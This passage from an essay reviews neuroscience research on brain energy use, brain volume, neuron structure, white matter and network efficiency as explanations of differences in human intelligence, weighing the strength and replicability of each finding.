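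The effort explanation also fails to account for a study from the same year in which everyone worked on the same problems. Haier and Benbow (1995), in *Sex differences and lateralization in temporal lobe glucose metabolism during mathematical reasoning*, scanned 44 students, half of them women, while they answered 23 questions from the mathematics section of the SAT. Half of each sex had scored above 700 on that section and half between 410 and 540. The high scorers got nearly all the questions right, and the others a little more than half. The high scorers also used about 12 percent more glucose, although this difference was not significant (*p* = 0.087). If difficulty raises energy use, the lower scorers should have used more.

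Men who answered more questions correctly used more glucose in several parts of the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, with significant correlations between 0.42 and 0.55. No correlation in the women's temporal lobes exceeded 0.17. With 22 people in each group, this difference between the sexes could easily be chance, even in the region with the widest gap, 0.55 against 0.04. Haier and Benbow also tested many regions without strictly correcting for the number of tests, which makes some chance findings likely.

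In 2009 the psychologists Aljoscha Neubauer and Andreas Fink reviewed studies of this kind and concluded that more intelligent people tend to show less brain activity on easy tasks and more on difficult ones. This pattern would reconcile the early results with those of Larson and colleagues. It also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, since almost any result can fit if researchers decide afterwards whether a task was easy.

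Basten, Stelzel and Fiebach (2013), in *Intelligence is differentially related to neural effort*, argued that whether higher scorers show more or less neural effort also depends on the brain region. They scanned 52 students with functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. The students had to remember four letters, sort them into alphabetical order, or keep updating the set as new letters arrived. Students with IQs above 100 showed a larger increase in activity than those with IQs below 100 in regions that become more active during such tasks, and a smaller decrease in regions that become less active. The two groups performed the tasks about equally well.

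Basten and colleagues count both increases and decreases in activity as neural effort. By that definition, the more intelligent students were less efficient in the first set of regions, where activity rose, and more efficient in the second, where it fell. But a decrease in activity presumably saves energy. The more intelligent students' activity rose more in the first set and fell less in the second, so both findings suggest that they used more energy in these regions. The researchers found no brain region with significantly less activity in students with higher IQs.

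Functional MRI measures changes from a baseline, so it cannot show how many watts anyone's brain was using. The increase in the task regions was also no longer statistically significant after a correction for small differences in performance (*p* = 0.07). The relationship with IQ did not change as the task got harder, although the 2009 review suggests it should have, but even the hardest version may have been fairly easy for university students.

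The evidence for neural efficiency is therefore much weaker than the early correlations suggested. Practice can make the same brain use less energy on a task by improving its methods. But the claim that intelligent people's brains generally use less energy rests mainly on small studies, and later studies often found the opposite.

### Energy use at rest

Because thinking adds so little to the brain's energy use, resting measurements should be a better guide to total power. They also don't require choosing a fair task. But most of the larger studies measure blood flow or relative glucose use rather than energy use itself.

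In *Cerebral Blood Flow during Rest Associates with General Intelligence and Creativity* (2011), Takeuchi, Taki and colleagues measured brain blood flow in 62 university students as they rested with their eyes closed and tried not to think about anything in particular. After adjusting for age, sex, mood and creativity, a score one standard deviation higher on Raven's matrices went with gray matter blood flow that was 0.27 standard deviations higher on average.

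This result only just reached significance (*p* = 0.035), and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.53. Takeuchi and colleagues ran many analyses and ask readers to treat the findings with caution until someone replicates them. Bad mood and test scores predicted blood flow equally well, each with a coefficient of 0.27. University students also have a narrow range of ability, which may have weakened the correlation.

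Blood flow is only a rough guide to energy use. In the repeated scans by Madsen and colleagues, blood flow fell by about 5 percent while people lay in the scanner for an hour, but oxygen use did not. Blood flow can also change with caffeine or the amount of hemoglobin in the blood, because the body adjusts flow to keep the oxygen supply steady.

Suppose, though, that the coefficient of 0.27 is correct and applies to energy as well. With a spread of 14 to 21 percent in the brain's power use, a person who scores one standard deviation above average would be expected to use 4 to 6 percent more power than average, or less than 1 watt. If the relationship stayed linear, someone four standard deviations above average, rarer than one person in 30,000, would still use only about 15 to 23 percent more, or a few watts.

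A Korean study, *Resting State Glucose Utilization and Adult Reading Test Performance* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2020), found a similar correlation in a larger group of 271 people aged 55 to 87 with no signs of dementia. People with higher estimated IQs tended to use more glucose in parts of the frontal lobes and in a nearby region that processes touch. The correlations were about 0.2, so glucose use in these places explained about 4 percent of the variance in estimated IQ.

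Even this is probably too high, because the researchers calculated the correlations only in places where a search of the whole brain had already found a significant relationship. They also estimated IQ from how well people read irregular words aloud, which depends on schooling as well as ability. Most importantly, they measured glucose use relative to the pons, a part of the brainstem, and not in absolute terms. A person with a high score could therefore have relatively active frontal lobes while their brain used less energy overall.

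In older people, disease may explain part of the relationship, since damaged blood vessels or early dementia can lower both energy use and test scores. Lee and colleagues addressed one such possibility by leaving out 36 people with deposits of amyloid, a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease, and the correlation stayed about the same.

In the most recent of these studies, *Relationships between cerebral blood flow and cognition in young adults*, Piazza, Schmithorst and colleagues (2026) measured resting blood flow in 88 people aged about 20, 72 born very preterm and 16 born at term. In the whole group, blood flow was not related to IQ in any region. Among the 16 born at term, those with higher IQs had less blood flow in several regions, the opposite of what Takeuchi and colleagues found in students of nearly the same age. Sixteen people are too few to settle the matter, and very preterm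 birth can injure the brain in ways that might hide a relationship in the other 72.

The resting studies are consistent with a weak positive relationship, a weak negative one or none. They don't support the idea that very able people's brains use far more energy. None of them made the measurement needed for the argument, the absolute oxygen or glucose use of the whole brain in a few hundred healthy people who have also taken a good intelligence test.

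### Intelligence as a problem of energy supply

Energy could matter for intelligence even if high and low scorers use the same number of watts. In *Toward a Molecular Biology of Human Intelligence*, Gargus and Haier (2025) propose that differences in intelligence reflect a tradeoff between the energy demands of the recently evolved human brain and the metabolic systems that support it. In their account, the human brain could expand only because a rich diet, including shellfish from the coast of southern Africa, protected it from a "blackout" of its energy supply. People today would still differ in how well that supply meets the brain's demands.

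The strongest reason not to dismiss energy is that averages could easily miss a brief, local shortage. The brain stores almost no fuel, as Jamadar and colleagues note, so the blood must deliver glucose as cells need it. A hard problem may raise demand in a few regions by much more than the 5 percent seen in the brain as a whole. If the supply to those regions fell short for a few seconds at a time, reasoning could suffer even though total power hardly changed. A PET scan that adds up glucose use over half an hour would not detect this.

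Gargus and Haier draw their evidence mainly from evolution and genetics. They focus on the precuneus, a region toward the back of the brain. It has expanded more than any other part of the cortex since humans split from chimpanzees, and it has the highest energy use at rest. They connect its growth with "human accelerated regions", short stretches of DNA that changed unusually fast in human evolution. Many of these act as switches for genes involved in brain development. Genes associated with IQ and years of schooling often lie near such switches, and some of these genes affect energy metabolism.

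None of this shows that energy supply limits intelligence in healthy people. The precuneus uses a lot of energy in everyone, so its high energy use alone does not explain why one person reasons better than another. The same sets of genes also help to build neurons and the connections between them, so a variant could raise test scores that way without affecting the energy supply. Gargus and Haier acknowledge that findings linking brain measurements to intelligence are inconsistent and do not establish strong causal relationships.

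The proposal also makes no clear prediction about total energy use. High scorers might use more because their supply is better, or less because their demand is lower. To test the proposal, researchers would have to load the brain heavily and see whether energy supply keeps up better in high scorers.

In 2018, the psychologist David Geary proposed more specifically that *g* is based on the efficiency of mitochondria, the structures inside cells that turn fuel into adenosine triphosphate (ATP), the molecule that powers most of the cell's work. Every neuron depends on mitochondria, so people with better ones should do somewhat better on every kind of mental test, which is the pattern that *g* describes. The hypothesis is compatible with equal brain energy use as measured above, because two brains could burn the same amount of oxygen and the one with better mitochondria would get more usable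 energy from it.

Critics object that the brain's energy supply depends on more than mitochondria. Efficient mitochondria are useless without fuel, and less efficient ones with a reliable supply would do better. The blood vessels and support cells that deliver glucose might therefore matter as much as the mitochondria. Another objection is that *g* need not have a single biological cause. Scores on different tests can also correlate if, for example, each test draws on several mental processes and different tests share some of them.

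A cell can make at most about 30 to 32 molecules of ATP from one molecule of glucose, so more efficient mitochondria could not multiply the brain's usable energy many times over. They could still matter by preventing failures, such as neurons firing unreliably when energy runs short.

If Geary or Gargus and Haier are right, step 2 of the argument could hold while step 3 fails. People's brains would use energy at similar rates but differ in the quality of the parts that deliver and convert it, so better hardware would explain part of the gap in ability.

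## How much does brain size matter?

The argument also assumes that people's brains differ little in size. Researchers have studied brain size far more than energy use, because an ordinary MRI scan measures a person's brain volume directly. People with larger brains tend to have higher IQs, but estimates of the correlation range from 0.10 to 0.51. Size would therefore explain between 1 and 26 percent of the variance in IQ.

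### Three decades of estimates

Before scanners, researchers estimated brain size from head circumference and similar measures. Willerman, Schultz and colleagues (1991) were the first to use MRI, in *In Vivo Brain Size and Intelligence*. They scanned 40 students and found a correlation of 0.51 between brain size and intelligence after adjusting for body size. Because the sample was so small, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 0.24 to 0.71.

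The estimated correlation between brain volume and intelligence has fallen as researchers have pooled more samples. A 2003 meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, gave 0.37 for 14 samples. Two years later the psychologist Michael McDaniel pooled 37 samples totaling 1,530 healthy people and got 0.29, which he corrected to 0.33. *Meta-analysis of associations between human brain volume and intelligence differences* (Pietschnig, Penke and colleagues, 2015) reported a correlation of 0.24 in 148 samples with more than 8,000 people, some of them patients.

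Gignac and Bates (2017), in *Brain volume and intelligence*, thought this estimate was too low. They reanalyzed the data on healthy adults from the same collection, found a correlation of 0.31, and argued that it is about 0.40 when intelligence is measured well.

*Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) is the largest meta-analysis so far, covering 194 samples and more than 26,000 people. The correlation in healthy people is again 0.24. The researchers repeated the analysis in 432 ways, varying which samples they included and how they combined them. The results ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, with most in the 0.20s.

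### Why the estimates differ

Selective reporting probably explains much of the decline. Suppose the true correlation is 0.24. In a study of 40 people, a correlation is statistically significant only if it is at least 0.31, which will happen about a third of the time. If researchers publish only the significant results, the published correlations will be too high, even though each is reported accurately.

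For the 2015 meta-analysis, Pietschnig's group asked other researchers for unpublished correlations. The average was 0.30 in published results and 0.17 in unpublished ones. In the 2022 collection the gap was smaller, with averages of 0.25 for published results and 0.21 for unpublished ones, and was not statistically significant. Two methods of estimating how many weak results are missing would lower the published average to 0.20 or 0.21. Early studies also found stronger correlations than later ones, and in healthy samples the correlation fell by roughly 0.05 per decade.

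Gignac and Bates saw no sign of such bias. Pietschnig and colleagues reply that Gignac and Bates included unpublished results in their tests, which would hide any bias in the published ones. Both groups agree that the correlation is real. If it were zero, significant results would be spread evenly from barely to highly significant, but highly significant ones are much more common.

The quality of the intelligence test matters too, because a short or narrow test adds noise, which weakens correlations. Gignac and Bates graded tests by their number of subtests, range of abilities and length. Raven's matrices alone count as "fair", since they cover only one kind of reasoning. An "excellent" measure has at least nine subtests, covers at least three kinds of ability and takes 40 minutes or more. The correlation with brain volume was 0.21 for fair tests, 0.32 for good ones and 0.39 for excellent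 ones. This trend is their main reason for proposing a correlation of 0.40.

The larger collection supports this only in part. Among healthy people, the uncorrected correlation was 0.31 with excellent tests and 0.19 with good ones. The few samples with fair tests gave 0.33, which doesn't fit the trend, but that estimate is very imprecise. When Pietschnig's group applied Gignac and Bates's preferred criteria to the 2022 data, they got 0.34 rather than 0.40.

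The third reason is range restriction, since many studies recruit university students. The usual correction is:

corrected *r* = *r* × *u* / √(1 + *r*² × (*u*² − 1))

Here *u* is the standard deviation of IQ in the population divided by that in the sample. If the students' IQs have a standard deviation of 12 instead of 15, then *u* is 1.25, and an observed correlation of 0.24 becomes about 0.30.

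With this kind of correction, the 2022 estimate for healthy people rises from 0.24 to 0.29. The correction makes sense here because the question is about people in general. But it requires knowing how much IQ varied in each sample, which was available for only 69 of the 123 samples of healthy people, so part of the rise may come from leaving out the others.

Selective reporting inflates the published correlation between brain size and intelligence, while poor tests and narrow samples lower it. For a good test given to the general population, a correlation of around 0.3 seems reasonable, and 0.40 is better treated as an upper limit.

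### Very large samples

A single large study can avoid some of these problems. UK Biobank, a health project that recruited about half a million British adults, has scanned the brains of many of them in the same way. *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (Nave, Jung and colleagues, 2018) used its data on 13,608 people. The researchers published their analysis plan in advance, which made it hard to drop or adjust a disappointing result.

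The correlation between brain volume and test scores was 0.19 after controlling for age, sex, height and genetic ancestry. An extra 100 cubic centimeters of brain, a little under a tenth of the average, was associated with a score about 2 IQ points higher and 0.4 more years of schooling. Volume explained only about 2 percent of the variance in scores beyond what the other variables explained.

These figures are probably too low, because the test gave people only two minutes to answer 13 questions. When people took it more than once, their scores correlated at only 0.60 to 0.69. Correcting for this noise, by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the test's reliability, raises 0.19 to about 0.25 (0.19 / √0.60).

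*Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (Cox, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) used four tests, covering reasoning, speed and task switching, to estimate the general factor they share. This removes much of the noise in each test. The general factor's correlation with brain volume was 0.276, and the large sample narrowed the 95 percent confidence interval to between 0.25 and 0.30.

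Cox and colleagues also used five measures of the whole brain together to predict general intelligence. These were the volume of gray matter, the volume of healthy white matter (the brain's wiring), the amount of visibly damaged white matter, and two indicators of the wiring's condition based on how freely water moves along it. Combined, they explained about 6 percent of the variance in *g*.

That total can't be exactly right, because gray matter volume alone had a coefficient of 0.281, which corresponds to nearly 8 percent, and adding more measures should never make a prediction worse. The discrepancy probably arose because the researchers fitted separate models to data with many missing values. Either way, the additional measures contributed little.

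The combined measures explained 5.4 percent of the variance in people up to about age 63 and 13.6 percent in older people. An earlier study of people aged about 73 found 18 to 21 percent. Some brains shrink or suffer damage in old age while others stay healthy, so the higher figures may partly reflect how well people's brains have aged rather than differences present since youth.

More recent work has looked at the cortex, a folded sheet whose volume depends on its area and thickness. In 2024, *Brain maps of general cognitive function and spatial correlations* combined several groups of participants and found coefficients, roughly comparable to correlations, of 0.18 between general cognitive function and the cortex's total volume, 0.15 for its area and 0.07 for its average thickness. In *Cerebral cortical structures linked to intelligence*, Chou, Fiecas and colleagues (2025) found that area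 explained 2.7 percent of the variance in scores on UK Biobank's two-minute test.

### What equal brains would change

Suppose everyone had a brain of the same volume. With a correlation of 0.24 in place of Yudkowsky's rough figure of 0.3, and still assuming a linear relationship, the numbers are:

expected gain from one extra standard deviation of volume = 0.24 × 15 = 3.6 points

standard deviation of IQ at equal volume = 15 × √(1 − 0.24²) ≈ 14.6 points

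On a bell curve, the average gap between two randomly chosen people is 2/√π, or about 1.13, times the standard deviation. For IQ, that is about 16.9 points in the whole population and about 16.4 points among people with the same brain volume, so matching people for brain size reduces the average gap by about half a point.

The table repeats the calculation for the correlation of 0.40 that Gignac and Bates propose. The last row gives the chance that, of two people picked at random, the one with the larger brain also has the higher IQ. This chance would be 50 percent if brain size and IQ were unrelated.

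| | *r* = 0.24 | *r* = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain from one extra standard deviation of volume | 3.6 points | 6.0 points |
| Standard deviation of IQ at equal volume | 14.6 | 13.7 |
| Average gap between two people at equal volume | 16.4 points | 15.5 points |
| Chance that the larger brain goes with the higher IQ | 58% | 63% |

So the dispute over the correct correlation makes little difference to the argument. Even if the correlation were 0.40, people with equal brain volumes would differ in IQ about 92 percent as much as people in general.

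In the sample that Cox and colleagues used, brain volume averaged 1,168 cubic centimeters, with a standard deviation of 111, or about 9.5 percent of the average. An IQ of 160 is four standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation between IQ and brain volume is 0.24, people with that IQ should on average have brains 0.96 standard deviations (4 × 0.24), or about 9 percent, larger than normal. With a correlation of 0.40, the difference would be about 15 percent.

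At 3.6 IQ points per standard deviation of brain volume, we would predict an IQ of 160 from size alone only for a brain about 2.6 times the average volume. This supports Yudkowsky's inference that von Neumann did not need a brain twice the usual size, though the linear relationship may well break down long before that size.

These figures all use brain volume, which is only a rough measure of the brain's hardware. If ability depends on the number of neurons, which volume indicates imprecisely, then equalizing neuron counts might narrow the gaps in ability more than equalizing brain volume would.

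### Siblings and genes

These calculations only measure how well brain size predicts intelligence, and a third factor such as childhood nutrition could still explain the correlation. Comparing siblings helps control for such factors, because siblings usually grow up in the same home with similar food and schools.

*The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (Lee, McGue and colleagues, 2019) found that the sibling with the larger brain tended to score higher on intelligence tests. Earlier studies with fewer than 100 people had not found this. In the 2019 sample of 1,022 people, the within-family correlation between brain volume and intelligence was 0.18 after correction for measurement error. In a second sample of 2,698 people, the correlation between head circumference and intelligence was 0.19.

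Sibling comparisons also rule out an explanation based on how people choose partners. People with high IQs tend to choose taller partners, and their children inherit genes for both traits. After some generations, height and IQ can become correlated even if neither affects the other. Lee and Morris (2025), in *Three Promising Directions in the Study of Intelligence With Genetic Methods*, explain why the same process cannot account for the correlation between brain size and IQ within families. A child receives one of each parent's two copies of a gene at random. Which copy of a brain-size gene a child gets is independent of which copy of a distant IQ gene the child gets, so partner choice would not make the two traits correlate among siblings.

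An illness or a difficult birth could still affect one sibling's brain size and test scores but not the other's, and ability might influence brain growth rather than the reverse. Researchers have used genes to test the direction of the effect. If a larger brain raises intelligence, any genetic variant that enlarges the brain should also raise intelligence at least slightly. But a variant could raise intelligence without enlarging the brain, perhaps by improving the connections between neurons.

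The data fit this pattern fairly well. *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes* (Jansen et al., 2020) covered 47,316 people and found 24 variants clearly associated with brain volume. According to Lee and Morris, all 24 shifted IQ in the same direction as volume. If the two traits were unrelated, the chance of this would be about 1 in 17 million. Of 243 variants clearly associated with IQ, only 151, or 62 percent, shifted brain volume in the same direction as IQ.

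Lee and Morris conclude that the relationship is probably causal, but they advise caution because the pattern weakens as larger studies add more variants. They suggest that volume may be a proxy for something else, possibly the number of neurons in certain important regions. A variant could also affect brain volume and intelligence through separate mechanisms. Many of the genes linked to both help control cell growth, which could alter the quality of brain tissue as well as its amount.

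Chou and colleagues found genetic evidence that cortical surface area and intelligence affect each other. They used Mendelian randomization, which treats inherited variants as a natural experiment. Variants that enlarge the cortex's surface were associated with higher intelligence, and variants that raise intelligence were associated with a larger surface. More able people may do things that help their brains develop, or many of the variants may affect both traits.

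Head size in infancy is useful evidence because it comes before schooling. *Mendelian randomization suggests that head circumference, but not birth weight and length*, a 2021 study, found that children with genes for a larger head in infancy tended to do better on intelligence tests. Genes for greater weight or length at birth had no such effect, so faster growth in general does not seem to explain this.

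### Larger brains without higher scores

Men's brains are larger than women's by about 1.41 standard deviations, but studies find little or no difference in average intelligence. If the relationship between brain size and IQ within the population also applied between the sexes, men would score about 5 IQ points higher on average (1.41 × 3.6). In Chou and colleagues' sample, men had 11 percent more cortical surface but scored only 0.12 standard deviations higher on the short reasoning test, or just under 2 IQ points.

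Brain size is still correlated with intelligence within each sex. Cox and colleagues found correlations of 0.26 in women and 0.21 in men, a difference small enough to be chance. But other features of the brain must be able to make up for a difference in size. Nave and colleagues mention the thicker cortex that women tend to have as one possibility.

Another possibility is that much of the extra volume goes with a larger body. But body size does not explain the correlation between volume and test scores within the population, which rose only from 0.19 to 0.21 when Nave and colleagues stopped controlling for height.

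Megalencephaly is a group of conditions in which the brain grows abnormally large. Many people with it have epilepsy, delayed development or intellectual disability, although some have normal intelligence. The genetic faults that cause the extra growth often also disturb how neurons develop and connect. These cases show that more tissue is not enough to raise intelligence, but they don't show what a moderate amount of extra healthy tissue would do.

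Among ordinary adults in UK Biobank, too, the relationship between brain volume and test scores seemed to weaken or disappear at the extremes of brain size. The data there are sparse because few people have such brains, but the finding is still a reason not to expect every further standard deviation of volume to add 3.6 points.

Sibling and genetic studies suggest that the causal effect is somewhat smaller than the correlation. Taken at face value, the within-family result corresponds to roughly 2.7 IQ points per standard deviation of brain volume, and Chou and colleagues' genetic estimate to about 2 points per standard deviation of cortical surface area. Making a healthy brain a tenth larger might therefore raise a person's IQ by two or three points. Hardware matters a little even within our species, and it may matter much more between species, whose brains differ far more in size.

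## What else differs between brains of similar size?

Two brains with the same volume and power use can still differ in the shape of their neurons, the condition of their wiring and the pattern of their connections. Researchers have linked each of these differences to intelligence. Some would count as better hardware and others as better organization, so the argument depends on which ones account for the gaps in ability.

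### Sparser branches in the cortex

A neuron receives signals through branching fibers called dendrites and sends them on through a longer fiber, the axon. Both kinds of fiber are called neurites. In *Diffusion markers of dendritic density and arborization in gray matter*, Genç, Fraenz and colleagues (2018) studied neurites in living people with diffusion MRI, which tracks how water moves through tissue. Water inside a neurite moves mostly along its length, so researchers can use the pattern of movement to estimate how much of the tissue consists of neurites and how widely their directions vary. Genç and colleagues treat varied directions as a sign that dendrites branch a lot.

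The researchers gave a matrix reasoning test to 259 healthy adults aged 18 to 40. After they adjusted for age and sex, people with higher scores had slightly less dense neurites in the cortex (*r* = −0.13), and the neurites varied less in direction (*r* = −0.21). The researchers repeated the analysis on 498 people from the Human Connectome Project, an American brain-scanning study that used a different matrix test, and found correlations of −0.10 and −0.15. Each measure thus explained 1 to 4 percent of the variance in scores. When they put all their brain measures into one model, density still predicted scores in both samples, but variation in direction did so only in the first.

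Genç and colleagues suggest that high scorers tend to have sparser wiring because their brains have pruned unneeded connections more thoroughly, much as Haier proposed in the 1990s. Surplus connections could carry irrelevant signals and make the relevant ones harder to pick out. But the scans did not measure brain activity or energy use, so they don't test this mechanism. Adults also gain and lose connections as they learn, so sparse wiring could be partly a result of learning.

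*General Microstructure Factor Analysis of Diffusion MRI in Gray-Matter Predicts Cognitive Scores* (Brito, Cabeen and Laidlaw, 2025) looked for similar relationships in about 1,000 people from the Human Connectome Project. It combined measurements from 68 regions of the cortex into one overall factor for density and another for direction. Neither factor was significantly related to any of seven cognitive scores. This does not directly contradict the earlier finding, because the seven tests did not include matrix reasoning and the overall factors captured only 35 and 23 percent of the variation across regions. Still, if sparse wiring made the whole cortex more efficient, we would expect it to help with more than one kind of test.

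### Larger and faster neurons

Surgeons sometimes have to remove healthy tissue from the temporal lobe to reach a tumor or a source of seizures beneath it. In *Large and fast human pyramidal neurons associate with intelligence* (2018), Goriounova, Heyer and colleagues used such tissue from 46 patients who had taken an IQ test shortly before surgery. They kept slices of it alive, recorded electrical impulses from individual neurons and traced the neurons' dendrites.

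In the 25 patients whose dendrites researchers could trace, the average total length of dendrites per neuron correlated with IQ (*r* = 0.51). In 31 patients, researchers measured how steeply the voltage rises at the start of an impulse, which is different from how fast the impulse travels to the next neuron. Steeper impulses correlated with higher IQ (*r* = 0.41), and the correlation was slightly stronger when the neurons fired 20 to 40 times per second (*r* = 0.46). At that rate, impulses in patients with IQs above 100 kept an average of 84 percent of their initial steepness, compared with 74 percent in the other patients.

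The two findings may be connected. Goriounova and colleagues simulated the neurons they had traced, giving them all the same electrical properties so that only their shapes differed. Neurons with longer dendrites produced steeper impulses, which let them time their firing more precisely. The largest could follow an input that fluctuated 400 to 500 times per second, while smaller ones could follow only up to about 200. A large neuron could therefore pass on more of the information it receives.

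These correlations are much stronger than any for brain size in a large sample, but they come from very few people. The 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation of 0.51 runs from about 0.14 to 0.75. The researchers traced a median of two neurons per patient, all from about the same part of the temporal lobe. The 46 patients had an average IQ of about 90, and all but five took drugs for epilepsy. Illness or medication could have affected both their neurons and their scores, although the researchers found no relationship between the cell measurements and the patients' medical histories.

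A 2021 follow-up came from the same Amsterdam laboratory, so it is not an independent replication. In *Expansion of cortical layers 2 and 3 in human left temporal cortex*, Heyer, Wilbers and colleagues found that longer dendrites and steeper impulses went with higher verbal IQ in tissue from the left side of the brain, which usually handles language, but found no significant relationship on the right. The left-side results come from only 13 patients for dendrites and 10 for impulses. The right-side dendrites came from nine patients, so a correlation would have needed to exceed 0.67 to be significant.

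The results on dendrites also seem to conflict with those of Genç and colleagues, who describe intelligent people's neurons as having smaller and less branched dendrites. Goriounova and colleagues suggest that the larger neurons are further apart. If each neuron had 20 percent more dendrite but a cubic millimeter held 30 percent fewer neurons, the tissue would contain 16 percent less dendrite (1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84). Heyer and colleagues found some support for this in a separate group of 16 patients, where neurons were larger and more spread out when the upper layers of the cortex were thicker.

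### The condition of the wiring

White matter, the brain's wiring, consists of bundles of axons, most of them insulated with myelin. Researchers usually judge the condition of white matter by its fractional anisotropy, which is high when water moves mainly in one direction, as it does along intact, parallel fibers. They cannot tell from a low value whether the fibers are sparse, badly insulated or merely crossing one another.

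In *The latent organization of white matter microstructure*, Jungeblut, Genç and colleagues (2026) measured 52 white matter bundles in 365 adults aged 18 to 74. Higher anisotropy across the whole brain was associated with better matrix reasoning, with a coefficient of 0.26. Controlling for age reduced this to 0.14, or about 2 percent of the variance. A more specific marker of myelin, available for 150 of the participants, had a coefficient of 0.25, which fell to 0.11 after controlling for age and was no longer significant. Much of the raw relationship therefore arises because white matter and reasoning both tend to decline with age.

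Small studies have reported far stronger relationships. The review *Inferring neurocognition using artificial intelligence on brain MRIs* lists several correlations of about 0.5 between IQ and anisotropy in particular places, and warns that they may not replicate. *General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome* (Buchanan, Moodie and colleagues, 2026) reports that correlations between general ability and the condition of individual bundles were below 0.11 in UK Biobank.

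White matter probably affects intelligence partly by affecting speed. *White matter, cognition and psychotic-like experiences in UK Biobank* found that people with white matter in better condition reacted faster, and that their faster reactions statistically accounted for part of their higher general ability. We would expect this if white matter in better condition carried signals faster, but measurements taken at one time cannot show what caused what.

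### A network for reasoning

In 2007 Rex Jung and Richard Haier reviewed 37 brain-imaging studies and proposed the parieto-frontal integration theory. It holds that intelligence depends on a network of regions, mainly in the frontal lobes and in the parietal lobes, which are toward the back of the brain. Roughly, the parietal regions combine information from the senses, and the frontal regions use it to test possible solutions.

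Later studies partly support the theory. Gargus and Haier report that activity in two of its main regions correlates with IQ in more than 60 percent of studies, typically with coefficients of 0.30 to 0.40. But activity often differs a good deal between scans of the same person. Chou and colleagues adjusted for the total surface of the cortex and still found that people with more surface in an upper frontal area and an upper temporal area scored higher, so those areas seem to matter more than an average piece of cortex.

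Larger samples also show that the relevant network is much wider than in the original theory. Buchanan and colleagues divided the brain into 85 regions and found that local wiring was related to general ability in 62 to 72 of them, depending on the measure. These included deep structures such as the hippocampus.

The theory is also mainly about where in the brain the differences are. A frontal region could work better in one person than in another because it has more neurons, because its neurons are more reliable, or because the person has learned a better way to solve the problem. The theory is compatible with all three explanations.

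### Network efficiency as a test case

If intelligence depended on how the brain's connections are arranged, measures of the whole network should show it. Researchers treat brain regions as points and draw a link between two points when activity in the two regions tends to rise and fall together. They can then calculate the network's global efficiency:

global efficiency = average of 1 / (length of the shortest path), over all pairs of regions

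If every link has a length of 1, two directly linked regions add 1 to the total before averaging, while two regions whose shortest path has four links add 1/4. In an efficient network, information can get from any region to any other in few steps. A second measure, the clustering coefficient, is the share of pairs of a region's neighbors that are linked to each other. A network with high clustering has many tightly connected local groups.

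An early study of 19 people found shorter paths, and hence higher efficiency, in those with higher IQs. The idea that intelligent brains have efficient networks became widely accepted, although studies of 29, 54 and 1,096 people found no relationship between global efficiency and test scores. In *Investigating robust associations between functional connectivity based on graph theory*, Metzen, Stammen and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to four separate samples totalling more than 2,000 people, all scanned at rest. After they adjusted for age, sex, brain volume and head movement, the correlation between *g* and global efficiency ranged from −0.05 to 0.10 and was never significant.

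The results for clustering were only slightly better. Three of ten analyses found significant correlations, which averaged 0.10. One of these came from the first scan of the Human Connectome Project sample, but the correlation fell to 0.03 in a second scan of the same people on the same day.

Among the 1,007 people with complete scans, the correlation was −0.02, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.08 to 0.04. Noise could have weakened the correlation, since efficiency on one day agreed only moderately with efficiency on the next, with a reliability of 0.47. Correcting the upper end of the interval for this unreliability gives 0.04 / √0.47 ≈ 0.06, so even a perfect measure of resting efficiency would explain less than half a percent of the variance in the expected direction.

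Metzen and colleagues also picked regions whose efficiency correlated with *g* in one sample and tested them in the others. Only one of the 12 tests succeeded. In that test, eight regions chosen in the Human Connectome Project explained 9 percent of the variance in *g* among 274 people in Minnesota. Eight measurements unrelated to *g* would be expected to explain about 3 percent by chance, because the researchers recalculated the weight of each region for the new sample. In the other two samples, the same eight regions explained 3 percent and 1 percent.

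Other kinds of arrangement may still matter. A resting scan averaged over several minutes cannot show how a network reorganizes when someone works on a hard problem. Metzen and colleagues mention an earlier finding that the degree to which the brain is divided into modules fluctuates less over time in highly intelligent people, even though its average is unrelated to intelligence. They recommend studying these fluctuations and scanning people during tasks.

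### Predicting intelligence from connections

Researchers can also predict intelligence from hundreds or thousands of connections, without reducing the network to one number. The review *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports early results in which connections measured at rest predicted 20 percent of the variance in intelligence among 884 young adults, and a measure of how similar brain regions are in structure predicted 40 percent among 296, but it cautions that these results need replicating. With so many measurements and so few people, a model can easily fit patterns that exist only by chance, so it has to be tested on people whose data weren't used to build it.

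Buchanan and colleagues used diffusion MRI to map 818 white matter connections and measured how strongly each one was related to *g* in about 20,000 people, most of them from UK Biobank. They then used these results as weights to calculate a score for each of another 18,642 people in UK Biobank. The score's correlation with *g* was between 0.13 and 0.26, depending on how they measured the connections, so it explained about 2 to 7 percent of the variance in *g*.

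Accuracy was almost the same in the new people as in the first half of UK Biobank, which suggests that the weights do not reflect chance patterns. But the new people were in the same project and took the same tests, so the method might be less accurate elsewhere. The correlations were only 0.08 to 0.19 in a sample of 603 Scots aged about 73, even though their data had been used to help set the weights.

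The best predictions came from streamline counts, the number of fiber paths that a computer traces between two regions. Larger brains have more of these paths (*r* = 0.80 between streamline counts and brain volume). When the researchers corrected the counts for the size of each region, the average relationship between a region's wiring and *g* fell from 0.10 to 0.03, although they consider this correction imperfect. A map of 818 connections predicted intelligence no better than brain volume alone does in UK Biobank (*r* = 0.276).

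### Which findings are about hardware?

The table sorts the main findings into more parts, better parts and better arrangement.

| Finding | Most natural reading | Strength | Did it hold up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparser neurites (Genç and colleagues) | Better arrangement | −0.10 to −0.21 | In a second sample, but not with other tests and whole-cortex factors |
| Longer dendrites (Goriounova and colleagues) | More parts or better parts | 0.51 in 25 patients | Only in the same laboratory |
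| Steeper impulses (Goriounova and colleagues) | Better parts | 0.41 to 0.46 in 31 patients | Only in the same laboratory |
| White matter in better condition (Jungeblut and colleagues) | Better parts | 0.14 after adjustment for age | Yes, as a weak relationship |
| More white matter paths (Buchanan and colleagues) | More parts | 0.26 | In new people from the same project |
| Efficient network at rest (Metzen and colleagues) | Better arrangement | About 0 | No |

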